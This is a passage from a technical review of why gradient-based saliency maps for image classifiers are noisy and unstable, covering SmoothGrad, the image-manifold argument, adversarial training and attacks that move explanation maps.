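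They took CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes, and replaced the top left corner of every training image with a 10×10 patch of random values. A network trained on these images was about as accurate as before. The patch carried no information about the class, but the gradient maps still assigned scores to its pixels, even excluding the outermost ones, where a filter could also have picked up part of the real picture.

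The experiment shows that a gradient map can highlight pixels that are useless for the task, but not that it highlights pixels the network ignores. A non-zero gradient means that changing those pixels would change the score, which can be true of a network that never learned to ignore the patch. Such a map can therefore be accurate about the network, although Kim and colleagues call it untruthful.

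In a second experiment, the researchers switched off activations in the intermediate layers for 100 correctly classified images, either on the object or in the background. Switching off the object's activations reduced the correct class's lead much more than switching off the background's. Yet when the researchers compared the features by eye, background features seemed to pass through the layers about as readily as object features. They also saw small background gradients in the later layers grow as the backward pass multiplied them through the earlier layers.

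Their remedy, Rectified Gradient, blocks weak signals at every layer. If $a_i$ is a unit's activation and $R_i$ the gradient that reaches it, the backward pass continues through the unit only if

$$a_i R_i > \tau$$

Most of the comparisons use the 98th percentile as the threshold $\tau$, so only the top 2 per cent of units in each layer pass any gradient back. With a threshold of zero, the method becomes Guided Backprop multiplied by the input.

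To test the resulting rankings, they replaced some of the pixels in CIFAR-10 images with a constant value, retrained the network and measured its accuracy. If a method ranks pixels well, replacing its highest-ranked pixels should hurt accuracy, and replacing its lowest-ranked pixels should not. Lower scores are better in both columns.

| Ranking | Replacing the top pixels | Replacing the bottom pixels |
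|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.556 | 0.444 |
| Pixel gradient | 0.557 | 0.446 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.554 | 0.444 |
| Rectified Gradient | 0.539 | 0.338 |

The pixel gradient did no better than a random ranking. Rectified Gradient was only slightly better at finding the most useful pixels, but much better at finding pixels the network could do without. Its clean maps are weaker evidence, because a method that discards 98 per cent of the signals at each layer will produce a sparse map almost by design.

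This hypothesis is compatible with the pooling result. Unfiltered features can explain why the background gets any gradient, and pooling can explain why that gradient lands on scattered pixels.

### SmoothGrad explains a blurred model

SmoothGrad leaves the backward pass alone and averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image. The average of the gradients equals the gradient of the average, so if $p$ is the distribution of the noise,

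$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla S_c(x + \varepsilon)\big] = \nabla\, \mathbb{E}\big[S_c(x + \varepsilon)\big] = \nabla (S_c * p)(x)$$

The star stands for convolution, which blurs one function with another. With Gaussian noise and enough copies, SmoothGrad therefore gives the exact gradient of a different model, which scores an image by averaging the original model's scores over noisy versions of it. For a single ReLU unit, the derivative then rises gradually from 0 to 1 instead of jumping. Blurring also limits how fast the map can change when the image changes.

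The amount of noise determines what the map shows. Take a model with two pixels:

$$S(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 0.01 \sin(1000\, x_2)$$

The second pixel can never move the score more than 0.01 from its middle value, but its effect oscillates so rapidly that its gradient at $x_2 = 0$ is 10, while the first pixel's is 1. SmoothGrad lowers the second pixel's gradient to 6.1 at a noise level (standard deviation) of 0.001, to 1.4 at 0.002, and to 0.1 at 0.003. The first pixel's gradient stays at 1, so the two pixels swap places in the ranking between 0.002 and 0.003.

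In general, taking the gradient multiplies a ripple of frequency $\omega$ by $\omega$, and Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ multiplies it by $e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2/2}$. Together they give

$$\omega\, e^{-\sigma^2 \omega^2 / 2}$$

which is largest at $\omega = 1/\sigma$. Slow variation gets little weight because the gradient favours fast variation, and very fast variation gets little because the noise averages it away. What remains is a band of frequencies, and more noise moves the band towards slower ones.

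*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) works this out for a range of gradient methods. It proves that changing only the noise level can make attributions contradict each other in a version of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients before averaging. In this paper, frequency means how fast the score changes as a pixel's value changes, whereas Muzellec and colleagues measured how fast a map changes from one pixel to the next. The two tend to be correlated in practice.

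Choosing the noise level therefore means choosing what size of pixel change to explain, much as choosing the baseline in Integrated Gradients means choosing what to compare the image with. In the two-pixel model, the plain gradient correctly describes tiny changes and SmoothGrad correctly describes larger ones. Researchers chose the usual noise level by judging maps by eye, which favours whichever size of change gives the tidiest map. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour suggest either choosing the level whose band best matches the frequencies in the model or averaging over many levels.

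The blurred model departs further from the original for some networks than for others. In the softplus experiment, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues found that SmoothGrad lowered the average spatial frequency of the map from 0.390 to 0.286 for the ReLU network, but only from 0.202 to 0.196 for the smooth one. They treat the size of this change as a rough measure of lost faithfulness. By that measure, SmoothGrad is less faithful on the ReLU network, whose map was noisier to begin with.

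### A different random seed gives a different map

Training starts from random weights and uses the images in random order. Two networks that differ only in these respects can be equally accurate and still give clearly different maps for the same picture.

Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 copies of ResNet18, a smaller residual network, on Imagenette. All of them reached between 87.4 and 89.1 per cent accuracy. For each picture, the researchers computed the average map $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of each pixel's score across the networks, and took the ratio of their overall sizes:

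$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\lVert \sigma \rVert}$$

For pixel gradients, this signal-to-noise ratio was 0.59, so the part that varied between networks was about 70 per cent larger than the part they shared. If the variation is independent between networks, two networks' maps would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.26, where 1 means the maps give all pixels the same relative weights.

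Other methods did not solve the problem. On the same networks, Integrated Gradients scored 0.70, or 0.68 with SmoothGrad added, while LIME scored 1.00 and SHAP 0.39. Only Grad-CAM, which is computed from the last feature maps, scored clearly above 1, at 2.36. SmoothGrad can make each map look cleaner without making the maps match across networks, because it averages over versions of the image rather than versions of the network.

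To see which design choices matter, Woerl and colleagues trained many small networks on pictures of clothing. The ratio rose with wider layers and fell with extra layers. It dropped sharply when they added either ReLU units or max-pooling. But replacing ReLU with softplus in a larger network made little difference, so the smooth activations that reduce grain do not seem to make maps reproducible. In a separate set of ResNet18 runs, starting every network from the same weights raised the ratio only from 0.69 to 0.83. The order of the training images must account for some of the remaining variation.

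None of this shows that an individual map is wrong. Woerl and colleagues suspect that the networks partly rely on different features of the same object, in which case their maps should differ. The variation matters most to someone who wants to learn about the data, such as a pathologist looking for signs of a tumour's prognosis. For that purpose, the researchers recommend averaging the maps of many networks. Averaging 30 raises the ratio by a factor of about $\sqrt{30}$, or 5.5, but takes 30 times as much training. The average is less useful for checking one particular network before using it, because it describes what the networks have in common.

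### Vision transformers have a grid of their own

Vision transformers split a picture into square patches, often 16×16 pixels, and use a mechanism called attention to set how much each patch draws on the others. They have no max-pooling, so if pooling were the main cause of the noise, their gradient maps should be much cleaner than those of networks that use it.

By some measures, transformers have less noisy pixel gradients. The filter of Muzellec and colleagues barely improved the pixel gradient's score on a transformer, which suggests that there was less noise to remove. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues measured how much SmoothGrad changed the average spatial frequency, and found a change of 0.017 on ResNet50 but only 0.001 on a transformer. They attribute the difference more to the transformer's architecture than to its smoother activation function.

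But the patches also leave marks in the gradient. The first layer applies the same weights to each patch separately, so the gradient within each patch is a mixture of the same learned templates, and nothing makes the gradients of neighboring patches match at their edges. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) compares a transformer with two residual networks, using input gradients to map how the pixels of a training image influence a prediction, and describes visible 16×16 blocks in the transformer's maps. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) reports a finer texture in gradient maps from Swin, a transformer that computes attention within small windows. The texture lines up with the windows, though this was observed by eye, not measured.

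Attention adds a further source of noise. Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, describe a transformer layer as multiplying its input by weights that themselves depend on the input. With a single number, the layer computes $g(x)\,x$, and its derivative is

$$g(x) + g'(x)\,x$$

The first term is the weight the layer applied to this input. The second measures how that weight would change if the input changed slightly. If $g$ has small, fast ripples, the second term can be much larger than the first even though the weight is almost constant.

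DAVE drops the second term at every layer. It then averages the result over slightly rotated and noisy copies of the image, which suppresses the patch grid because the grid does not rotate with the picture. On ViT-B, a standard transformer, the highest-scoring point fell on the right object 33 per cent of the time with gradient×input, 34 per cent with SmoothGrad and 60 per cent with DAVE. An earlier version of LRP adapted to attention reached 58 per cent, so most of the improvement on that network does not depend on DAVE's specific steps. On DeiT-III, a more recently trained transformer, DAVE scored 66 per cent and the adapted LRP 54.

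A map can point to the object and still be unfaithful, since the network may be using the background. Dropping the second term also means the map no longer shows how the score would respond to a small change in a pixel, because such a change would alter the attention weights too.

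## Gradients along directions that real images never take

Pixel gradients are also noisy because training hardly constrains them in directions along which real images don't vary. Training adjusts a network's scores on real images, which vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels would allow. A network can therefore classify photographs well and still have large gradients that look like static.

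### Many gradients fit the same data

Suppose that an image has only two pixels, and that in every real image both have the same value. Three models could be

$$f_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad f_2 = 2x_1, \qquad f_3 = 101x_1 - 99x_2$$

All three give 1 for the image (0.5, 0.5) and agree on every other real image, so no amount of real image data can distinguish them. But their gradients are (1, 1), (2, 0) and (101, −99), and in the last, the two pixels appear to have very large and opposite effects.

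The real images in this example lie on a line. Many researchers think that photographs lie near a curved surface in pixel space, called the image manifold, which has far fewer dimensions than pixel space itself. Random pixel values practically never produce a picture, and a photograph can change slightly in only a limited number of ways and still look like a photograph. For example, the light can get brighter or the dog can turn its head. The directions of these small changes make up the tangent space at that image. In the two-pixel example, the only tangent direction is (1, 1), which brightens both pixels equally.

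Any gradient splits into a part in the tangent space and a part perpendicular to it. All three models have the same tangent part, (1, 1). The perpendicular parts are (0, 0), (1, −1) and (100, −100), and the data do not determine them.

Training does not remove this second part by itself. In a linear model, each training step adds multiples of the training images to the weights, so the weights never move in a direction at right angles to all of the images. Whatever random values they had in that direction at the start, they keep. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that the same thing happens in a two-layer ReLU network if the data lie in a flat subspace. If $\ell$ of the $d$ dimensions are outside that subspace, and a fraction $p$ of the hidden units is on for a given image, the part of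 the gradient outside the subspace very probably has a length of at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{2} \cdot \frac{\ell}{d}}$$

When half the units are active and the data occupy almost none of the dimensions, this value is about 0.5. The stray gradient is larger when the data occupy fewer dimensions. Under some further conditions, a small change to the image in these directions is enough to flip the prediction.

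Real images lie fairly close to a flat subspace, though not exactly in one. Melamed and colleagues found that 216 directions account for 95 per cent of the variance in CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 values each. They also showed that the stray gradient shrinks if training starts from smaller weights or penalises large weights strongly enough. Many training recipes include a mild penalty of this kind, so the effect is probably weaker in practice than in the theorem.

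Other gradient-based methods have the same problem. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) compares two models that agree on all realistic data. One variable has no direct effect on the output, but in one of the models, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and two versions of Integrated Gradients all gave it a non-zero score. Someone can also manipulate a classifier's gradient maps by changing how the classifier behaves off the manifold. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) cites earlier work that did this, and makes a similar argument about the activations inside a network.

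### How much of a map lies in the tangent space

Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, proposed that attribution maps are more structured and more explanatory the closer they lie to the tangent space. For an attribution map $R$ they measure

$$\frac{\lVert \text{projection of } R \text{ onto the tangent space} \rVert}{\lVert R \rVert}$$

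which is 1 if the whole map lies in the tangent space and 0 if none of it does. The gradients of the three two-pixel models score 1, 0.71 and 0.01.

Even a random map scores above zero. On average, its squared length is spread evenly over all $d$ directions, so a $k$-dimensional tangent space contains about $k/d$ of it, and the score is about $\sqrt{k/d}$.

Computing the measure requires knowing the tangent space. The researchers therefore trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to a few numbers and then rebuilds the image from them, on handwritten digits. They used the rebuilding half to generate new digits from random numbers. These digits lie on a manifold whose shape is fully known, and the tangent space at each one can be calculated from how its pixels change as the numbers change. In this dataset, MNIST32, $k$ is 10 and $d$ is 1,024, so chance is about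 0.1.

A small convolutional network classified more than 99 per cent of these digits correctly. Its pixel gradients scored 0.31 on average, and gradient×input scored 0.40. Both scores are well above chance, but squaring them shows that only about 10 per cent of the gradient's squared length was in the tangent space, and about 16 per cent for gradient×input. When the researchers displayed the two parts separately, the tangent part followed the strokes of the digit. For a 3, it was negative where extra strokes would turn the digit into an 8. The other part was a scatter of positive and negative spots.

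Across six datasets, including chest X-rays and retinal photographs, pixel gradients always scored above chance but generally below SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and gradient×input. Some of gradient×input's advantage may come from multiplying by the image itself.

Bordt and colleagues then enlarged the digits to 256×256 pixels with bilinear interpolation, which calculates new pixels from their neighbours. The manifold still had 10 dimensions, but $d$ rose to 65,536 and the score expected by chance fell to about 0.012. Every method scored lower than it had on the small digits. The researchers suspect that, other things being equal, alignment gets harder as $k/d$ falls. The drop is consistent with this, but some of it may be due to a change of network, because they also switched from the small network to a ResNet18, whose pooling and strided layers add grain of their own.

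They also ran a user study with 30 students, who compared pairs of maps without being told what the maps were.

| Comparison | Average scores | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel gradient or gradient×input: which highlights the object better? | 0.27 and 0.43 | 36 and 217 of 300 |
| Part outside the tangent space or part inside it: which is more structured? | 0 and 1 | 0 and 580 of 600 |
| Two maps of the same digit: which is more structured? | 0.32 and 0.38 | 143 and 315 of 600 |

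In the remaining cases, the students judged the two maps similar. The study is good evidence that the measure captures what people see as structure, but it does not test whether the more structured map describes the network better.

A map can score 1 for alignment without any connection to the network. Bordt and colleagues point out that a random direction in the tangent space also looks structured, so they treat alignment as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation. When they removed the top-ranked pixels from MNIST32 images and retrained, accuracy fell more with rankings based on the tangent space alone than with those from any of the explanation methods. They note that ranking pixels this way would not work for images with irrelevant objects.

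### Accurate networks can have misaligned gradients

Bordt and colleagues proved that a classifier can generalise well without having gradients aligned with the tangent space of the data. They constructed data along a closed curve that runs parallel to the first coordinate axis for half of its length and at right angles to it for the other half. The sign of the first coordinate determines the class. A classifier with no test errors can then have a gradient that always points along the first coordinate axis, so the gradient lies in the tangent space for about half the data and at right angles to it for the rest.

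The same example counts against treating everything outside the tangent space as noise. The first coordinate determines the class, and the gradient correctly identifies it at every point on the curve.

In their networks, alignment started at chance, rose quickly in the first steps of training and then declined as the network fitted the labels more closely. It also rose at first when the labels were random, so part of the alignment comes from the images alone.

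### What an autoencoder can miss

For more complicated pictures, Bordt and colleagues could not generate realistic images from a small number of dimensions, so they passed existing images through an autoencoder and trained the classifiers on the reconstructions. The tangent space is then only an estimate, and its dimension depends on the autoencoder's design. For retinal photographs with 150,528 values, they used 6,272 dimensions, which gives a chance score of about 0.2. State-of-the-art autoencoders of the time needed almost as many dimensions as there are pixels, so with them every map would score close to 1.

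Some estimates of the true dimension are much lower. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) puts the dimension of the images in a typical ImageNet class at about 20. If $k$ were 20 for an image with 150,528 values, chance would be about 0.01. The paper's definitions of dimension differ from an autoencoder's, and one of them tends to give estimates that are too low. Still, when estimates range from 20 to several thousand, researchers can disagree widely about which part of a gradient is off the manifold.

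An autoencoder that strongly compresses images tends to blur fine detail. If a classifier uses that detail, the measure will count a real cue as off-manifold noise.

### Classifiers that use what people cannot see

In *Towards Human-Understandable Visual Explanations*, Wang, Oramas and Tuytelaars (2021) made one class of a dataset by altering 10,000 photographs of faces. They darkened regularly spaced rows of pixels by 10 per cent and put a small white square in a random place. The other class had neither alteration. Either cue is enough to separate the classes, but people notice the square much more easily.

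A small vision transformer reached 100 per cent accuracy. Its attention map, which shows how much it draws on each part of the image, had an overlap score (where 1 is a perfect match) of 0.18 with the striped area and 0.00 with the square. The researchers then smoothed the fine texture out of all the images and trained again. Accuracy was 99.8 per cent, and the overlap was 0.01 with the formerly striped area and 0.27 with the square. The first map would have looked like a failure to someone who did not know about the stripes. Similarly, computer-generated faces differ from real photographs mainly in their finest detail, and heatmaps for classifiers that detect such faces may be accurate even when they cover almost the whole picture.

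Ordinary photographs contain cues of this kind too. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for the few pixels that a network needs to recognise an image. They repeatedly masked the pixel whose loss reduced the network's confidence least, until only 5 per cent of the pixels were left. The surviving pixels look like scattered dots. This is how a ResNet18 and people did on CIFAR-10:

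| Classifier | Pixels shown | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 trained on full images | all | 95.2% |
| The same network | selected 5% | 94.8% |
| The same network | random 5% | 10.1% |
| New ResNet18 trained on the selected pixels | selected 5% | 95.0% |
| People | all | about 94% |
| People | selected 5% | 19.2% |

On ImageNet, a network trained and tested on a selected 10 per cent of each image reached 71.4 per cent accuracy over 1,000 classes. The pixels that were enough for a confident prediction often lay outside the object. They were mostly on the plate and table for a pizza, and in the sky for a traffic light.

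If a network can classify images from scattered pixels alone, a map of scattered dots could be a faithful explanation. But the selection procedure used the network's own predictions, so the pattern of surviving pixels may reveal the class, and a newly trained network could learn to classify by that pattern. Pixels that are enough on their own are also not necessarily the ones the network relies on when given the whole image. The selected pixels were also specific to one network. A second ResNet18, trained in the same way on full images, correctly classified only 25.8 per cent of the first network's pixel subsets.

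A more recent experiment shows how strongly networks respond to images far from the manifold. Salvatore and colleagues started from random static and changed it until a CIFAR-10 network was more than 90 per cent confident that it showed a particular class, such as a cat. They repeated this many times and estimated that the resulting images spanned about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 10 for real images of a class by the same measure. For CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, the estimate was more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions, and it was about the same for "a photo of a bedroom" and a meaningless string of letters. The static in a gradient map can therefore reflect the network's real sensitivity.

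Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should include the part of the gradient that lies along directions real images never take. Bordt and colleagues hold that attributions without a meaningful relationship to the data are not explanations, even if they matter a lot to the model. Carter and colleagues argue that if a network relies on nonsensical patterns, a faithful method should show them, and that methods biased towards what people expect could mislead. For someone checking a model, the second position seems right, because restricting the map to the tangent space could hide the fault they are looking for.

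### Sensitivity to a digit that is not there

A gradient map can also highlight non-random features that the prediction does not depend on. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, demonstrated this with BlockMNIST, a dataset in which the features that determine the class are known. Each image consists of two square blocks stacked vertically in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains the same pattern of lines in every image.

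The networks classified 99.99 per cent of these images correctly, and blanking out the line pattern changed almost none of their predictions. Yet their pixel gradients highlighted both blocks. When the researchers then trained networks on a version in which the digit was always at the top, the gradients highlighted only the digit.

Shah and colleagues use the term feature leakage for when the map for one image highlights places where the useful feature appears in other images. Suppose, for example, that an input has ten values. One of the first five is +1 or −1, depending on the class, and all the others are 0. The sum of the first five values always gives the right class. The gradient of this sum is 1 for each of the first five positions and 0 for the rest, whichever position holds the signal. Shah and colleagues proved that very wide networks with one hidden layer can learn a solution with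 the same property, even though such networks could in principle single out the right position.

Real BlockMNIST images never contain two digits, so drawing part of a digit over the line pattern would take the image off the manifold. The score would respond because the network has learned to recognise digits in both places. The gradient therefore correctly describes what a small change would do, but it will mislead a user who takes it to show what the prediction was based on.

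Leakage does not explain every irrelevant score. The random corner patch in the experiment by Kim and colleagues was uninformative in every image.

Shah and colleagues also tested gradients on ordinary datasets. They retrained one network on only the pixels with the largest gradients and another on only the pixels with the smallest, then compared their accuracy. For standard residual networks on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the pixels with the smallest gradients gave higher accuracy whenever the retraining used less than 40 per cent of each image. For a simpler network on photographs of house numbers, the pixels with the largest gradients gave higher accuracy. This test is less conclusive than BlockMNIST, because a retrained network may use pixels that the original one ignored.

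### Adversarial training removes much of the static

Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to small changes in the image. At each step, an attack searches for the small change to a training image that most harms the prediction, and the network then trains on the altered image. The resulting networks' gradient maps look far more like the object than those from standard training, even though the procedure isn't designed to improve explanations.

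*SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) compared standard and adversarially trained versions of two ImageNet classifiers. For a picture of a goblet, the standard networks' plain gradients looked like noise, while the adversarially trained networks' gradients showed the goblet's outline. On MNIST32, Bordt and colleagues found that adversarial training raised the gradient's score from 0.31 to 0.68, so the share of its squared length in the tangent space rose from about 10 to 46 per cent. On BlockMNIST, the gradients of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit. In the retraining test, these networks' largest gradients marked the more useful pixels on all four datasets.

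The two-pixel example shows why this might happen. Every model of the form

$$f = (1 + a)\,x_1 + (1 - a)\,x_2$$

gives the same outputs on real images, and the squared length of its gradient is $2 + 2a^2$. A penalty on large gradients pushes $a$ to zero, which leaves the gradient (1, 1), and this costs nothing in accuracy. Shrinking the remaining (1, 1) would change the outputs on real images, so there the penalty has to compete with the goal of classifying them correctly.

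Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, make this argument for networks in general. They call a network off-manifold robust if it responds less to changes that leave the manifold than to changes along it. They proved that, for very small random changes, this is equivalent to having gradients close to the tangent space. That is almost true by definition, since the gradient describes how a network responds to very small changes. The more important claim is that ordinary robust training produces off-manifold robustness, although it penalises sensitivity in all directions equally.

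They tested the claim on ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of robust training, at increasing strengths. With little or no robust training, the networks were more sensitive to changes off the manifold than along it. As the strength increased, sensitivity off the manifold fell while sensitivity along it stayed about the same. Beyond a certain point, sensitivity along the manifold fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply. The gradients looked most natural at intermediate strengths, judged by their similarity to the direction in which an image generator would change the picture to make it more typical of the data.

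Srinivas and colleagues add that it is not enough for a gradient to lie in the tangent space. Changing the background of a photograph can keep it on the manifold, but an ideal classifier would ignore a background unrelated to the class. To test this, they added a distracting letter A to images of digits. The standard network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the gap was much larger for the adversarially trained network. They acknowledge having no rigorous proof that robust training leads to off-manifold robustness. Their experiments also rely on an autoencoder to estimate the tangent space.

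The type of attack affects how the map looks. If an attack can change each pixel by up to $\varepsilon$, the most it can change a linear model's score is

$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{d} |g_i|$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient for pixel $i$. Training against this attack therefore penalises the sum of absolute gradients, which favours maps with a few large scores and many zeros. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, proved a version of this for two-layer ReLU networks, in the limit of many training images, many neurons and weak attacks.

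A pixel can have a score of zero even though it carries information. Suppose the second of two pixels always has half the value of the first, and the model has to output twice the first. A penalty on the sum of absolute gradients favours the gradient (2, 0), which gives the second pixel a score of zero. A penalty on the squared length favours (1.6, 0.8), which lies in the tangent space.

Adversarial training makes maps cleaner but also has drawbacks. In the comparison by Bansal and colleagues, ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy was 56 per cent with adversarial training and 76 per cent without it, and GoogLeNet's was 51 per cent instead of 69. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) confirms on three datasets that adversarial training makes maps sparser and more stable under noise added to the image, but finds that it can make them less stable on a measure that also takes the network's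 output into account. Smoothing the network's internal feature maps largely solved that problem.

### Whose noise it is

These comparisons apply the same explanation method, a plain pixel gradient, to both networks. Much of the noise disappears when only the training changes, which is strong evidence that much of it comes from the model rather than the method. Pooling and strides support the same conclusion because they are also part of the network.

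Adversarially trained networks still classify images differently from people. Carter and colleagues found that one such network also made confident predictions from sparse pixels that meant nothing to people. Salvatore and colleagues tested 18 networks and found that the more robust ones assigned a narrower range of images to a class, but even for the most robust, that range was generally far wider than the range of real images.

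Cleaning up an attribution map can hide a real difference between networks. Bansal and colleagues applied SmoothGrad to a standard ResNet-50 and compared the results with the plain gradients of its adversarially trained counterpart. As they averaged over more noisy copies, the two sets of maps became up to 1.4 times as similar, although the networks had not changed. Guided Backprop had a similar effect, raising the average similarity from 0.24 to 0.38. A user who saw only the cleaned-up map could easily conclude that the standard network ignores fine-grained noise, when its predictions are sensitive to it.

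## Explanations that change when the image looks the same

Changing a photograph too slightly for anyone to notice can produce a clearly different explanation map, even with the same network and explanation method. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give two reasons why this matters. An explanation that is right for one image should be roughly right for very similar images, and anyone using it to predict how the network will treat a similar image relies on this.

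### The local Lipschitz estimate

Their measure of instability compares how far the map moves with how far the image moves. If $R(x)$ is the attribution map for an image $x$, the local Lipschitz estimate is

$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{x' \text{ near } x} \frac{\lVert R(x) - R(x') \rVert_2}{\lVert x - x' \rVert_2}$$

In their experiments, "near" means that no value changes by more than 0.1.

A network with one input and one ReLU unit, $S = \max(0, x - 0.5)$, has a gradient of 0 when $x$ is below 0.5 and 1 when it is above. At $x = 0.51$, lowering the input by 0.01 switches the unit off and changes the gradient by 1. The Lipschitz estimate, which is the change in gradient divided by the change in input, is therefore 100. At $x = 0.501$ it is 1,000, although the score changes by only 0.001. For plain gradients, the estimate grows without limit as an image approaches a point where a unit switches.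 *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists a finite Lipschitz constant as one possible requirement for an attribution method and continuity as a weaker one, and plain gradients meet neither in practice.

Finding the worst neighbour is harder for a method such as LIME, because its output is not differentiable with respect to the image. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore used Bayesian optimisation, which only requires running the method. It computes the ratio for a few altered images, fits a statistical model to the results, uses the model to choose a promising image to try next, and repeats. They allowed 200 runs per image, or 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. The largest ratio found is a lower bound on the true maximum, because the search can miss worse neighbours, and it probably missed many with 40 tries in a space of 784 pixel values.

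Small continuous changes make no sense for categorical data such as criminal-risk records, so the researchers compared each record only with similar real records.

They set no threshold for an acceptable estimate and use the estimates only to compare methods. Even these comparisons are risky, because multiplying every score in a map by ten also multiplies the estimate by ten, while the heatmap looks the same.

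### Noisy digits and a dog

In their first image experiment, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola added faint Gaussian noise to an MNIST digit and explained the prediction again. The probability of the predicted class barely changed, but the maps changed visibly, and those from LIME and occlusion changed dramatically. They then searched near each of 100 test digits for the image that changed the explanation most. Every method was significantly affected, LIME most of all.

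LIME scores superpixels, so its result is surprising if the trouble comes from scoring single pixels. The researchers attribute the result to LIME's sparse maps, in which only a few superpixels have non-zero weights. When one of those weights drops to zero, all the pixels in that superpixel change together. If a superpixel has 50 pixels and a weight of 0.3, losing it moves the map by $0.3 \times \sqrt{50} \approx 2.1$, about seven times as far as losing a single pixel with the same weight.

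LIME also hides superpixels at random, so two runs on the same image can give different explanations. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, measured this instability on four small tabular datasets. They ran each method 50 times on the same input and counted how many of the top features had clearly separate ranges of scores. On two of the datasets, SHAP gave practically identical scores every time, and LIME had fewer of these clearly separated features than SHAP for every input tested with a random forest. On heart-disease data, LIME had at least as many as SHAP for 36 per cent of inputs. The Lipschitz estimate mixes this sampling noise with sensitivity to the image unless the researcher fixes the random draws.

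Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for the small change to a photograph of a bull mastiff that would most alter a residual network's gradient map. The altered photograph looks the same as the original, and the network's probability for "bull mastiff" fell only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the two gradient maps are very different. This is the worst case the search found for one photograph, so it shows that such changes exist but not how common they are.

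Explanations can also be unstable for data other than images. On a made-up dataset with two inputs, LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a linear classifier but unstable ones of a small neural network. Since the methods were the same in both cases, the network must contribute to the instability.

### Changes chosen to move the map

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched systematically for the alteration to an image that changes its map the most, without changing the predicted class or changing any pixel value by more than a set amount. They defined the change in the map in three ways. One search reduced the importance of the pixels that had the most, another moved the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and the third moved importance into a region they chose. In one example, the network still classified the image as a trailer truck,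 but the maps highlighted a cloud above the truck.

"Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile" tested plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP that compares each activation with its value for a reference image. The tests used 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, had classified correctly. Each map was rescaled so that its scores added up to 1, which removes differences in overall scale. The paper compared maps by the share of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels that stayed in the top 1,000, and by rank correlation, which is 1 if all pixels keep their order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

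As a control, researchers randomly moved every pixel value up or down by 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. For all three explanation methods, less than 30 per cent of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average. Two unrelated rankings of about 50,000 pixels would share about 2 per cent of their top 1,000. Deliberately chosen changes of the same size disrupted the explanations much more on both measures. Integrated Gradients was the hardest to disrupt, perhaps because it averages gradients along a path where the alteration reaches full strength only at the end.

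The result for random changes overstates their visible effect. Ghorbani and colleagues report that these changes disturbed small pockets of the map but left its overall shape much the same. Of their measures, the distance the map's centre of mass moved best matched what people see, and deliberately chosen changes moved it much further than random ones. Moving the highlight from the truck to the cloud takes a deliberate search for the right change.

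They also explain why a map can change so much while the prediction does not. In a network with more than one layer, the direction in pixel space that changes the gradient fastest is not necessarily the one that changes the score fastest. They attribute both kinds of fragility partly to the large number of input dimensions.

### Accurate maps of an unstable network

A gradient map gives the network's sensitivity at one exact input. If that sensitivity really does change abruptly between the original image and the altered one, both maps are correct even though they differ. Ghorbani and colleagues do not conclude from such differences that the explanation methods are broken.

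A simple case makes this precise. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* considers a model $S = H(w \cdot x)$, in which an activation function $H$ follows a weighted sum. Its gradient is $H'(w \cdot x)\,w$, so between two images the gradient moves by

$$\big| H'(w \cdot x') - H'(w \cdot x) \big| \, \lVert w \rVert \;\le\; \max |H''| \, \lVert w \rVert^2 \, \lVert x' - x \rVert$$

The local Lipschitz estimate therefore cannot exceed $\max |H''| \, \lVert w \rVert^2$, and both factors are properties of the network. For softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, the maximum of $H''$ is $\beta/4$, where $\beta$ controls how sharply the function bends. As $\beta$ grows, softplus approaches ReLU and the bound goes to infinity.

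If unstable maps can be accurate, a stability test meant to evaluate the explanation method partly evaluates the network instead. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) propose to fix this by counting images as similar only if they look alike and the network gives them nearly the same score for the predicted class. Ordinary noise often changes the score too much. For one of their images, random changes of up to 0.05 per pixel value led to a wrong prediction about half the time. To produce similar images that meet both conditions, they trained a small image generator for each picture.

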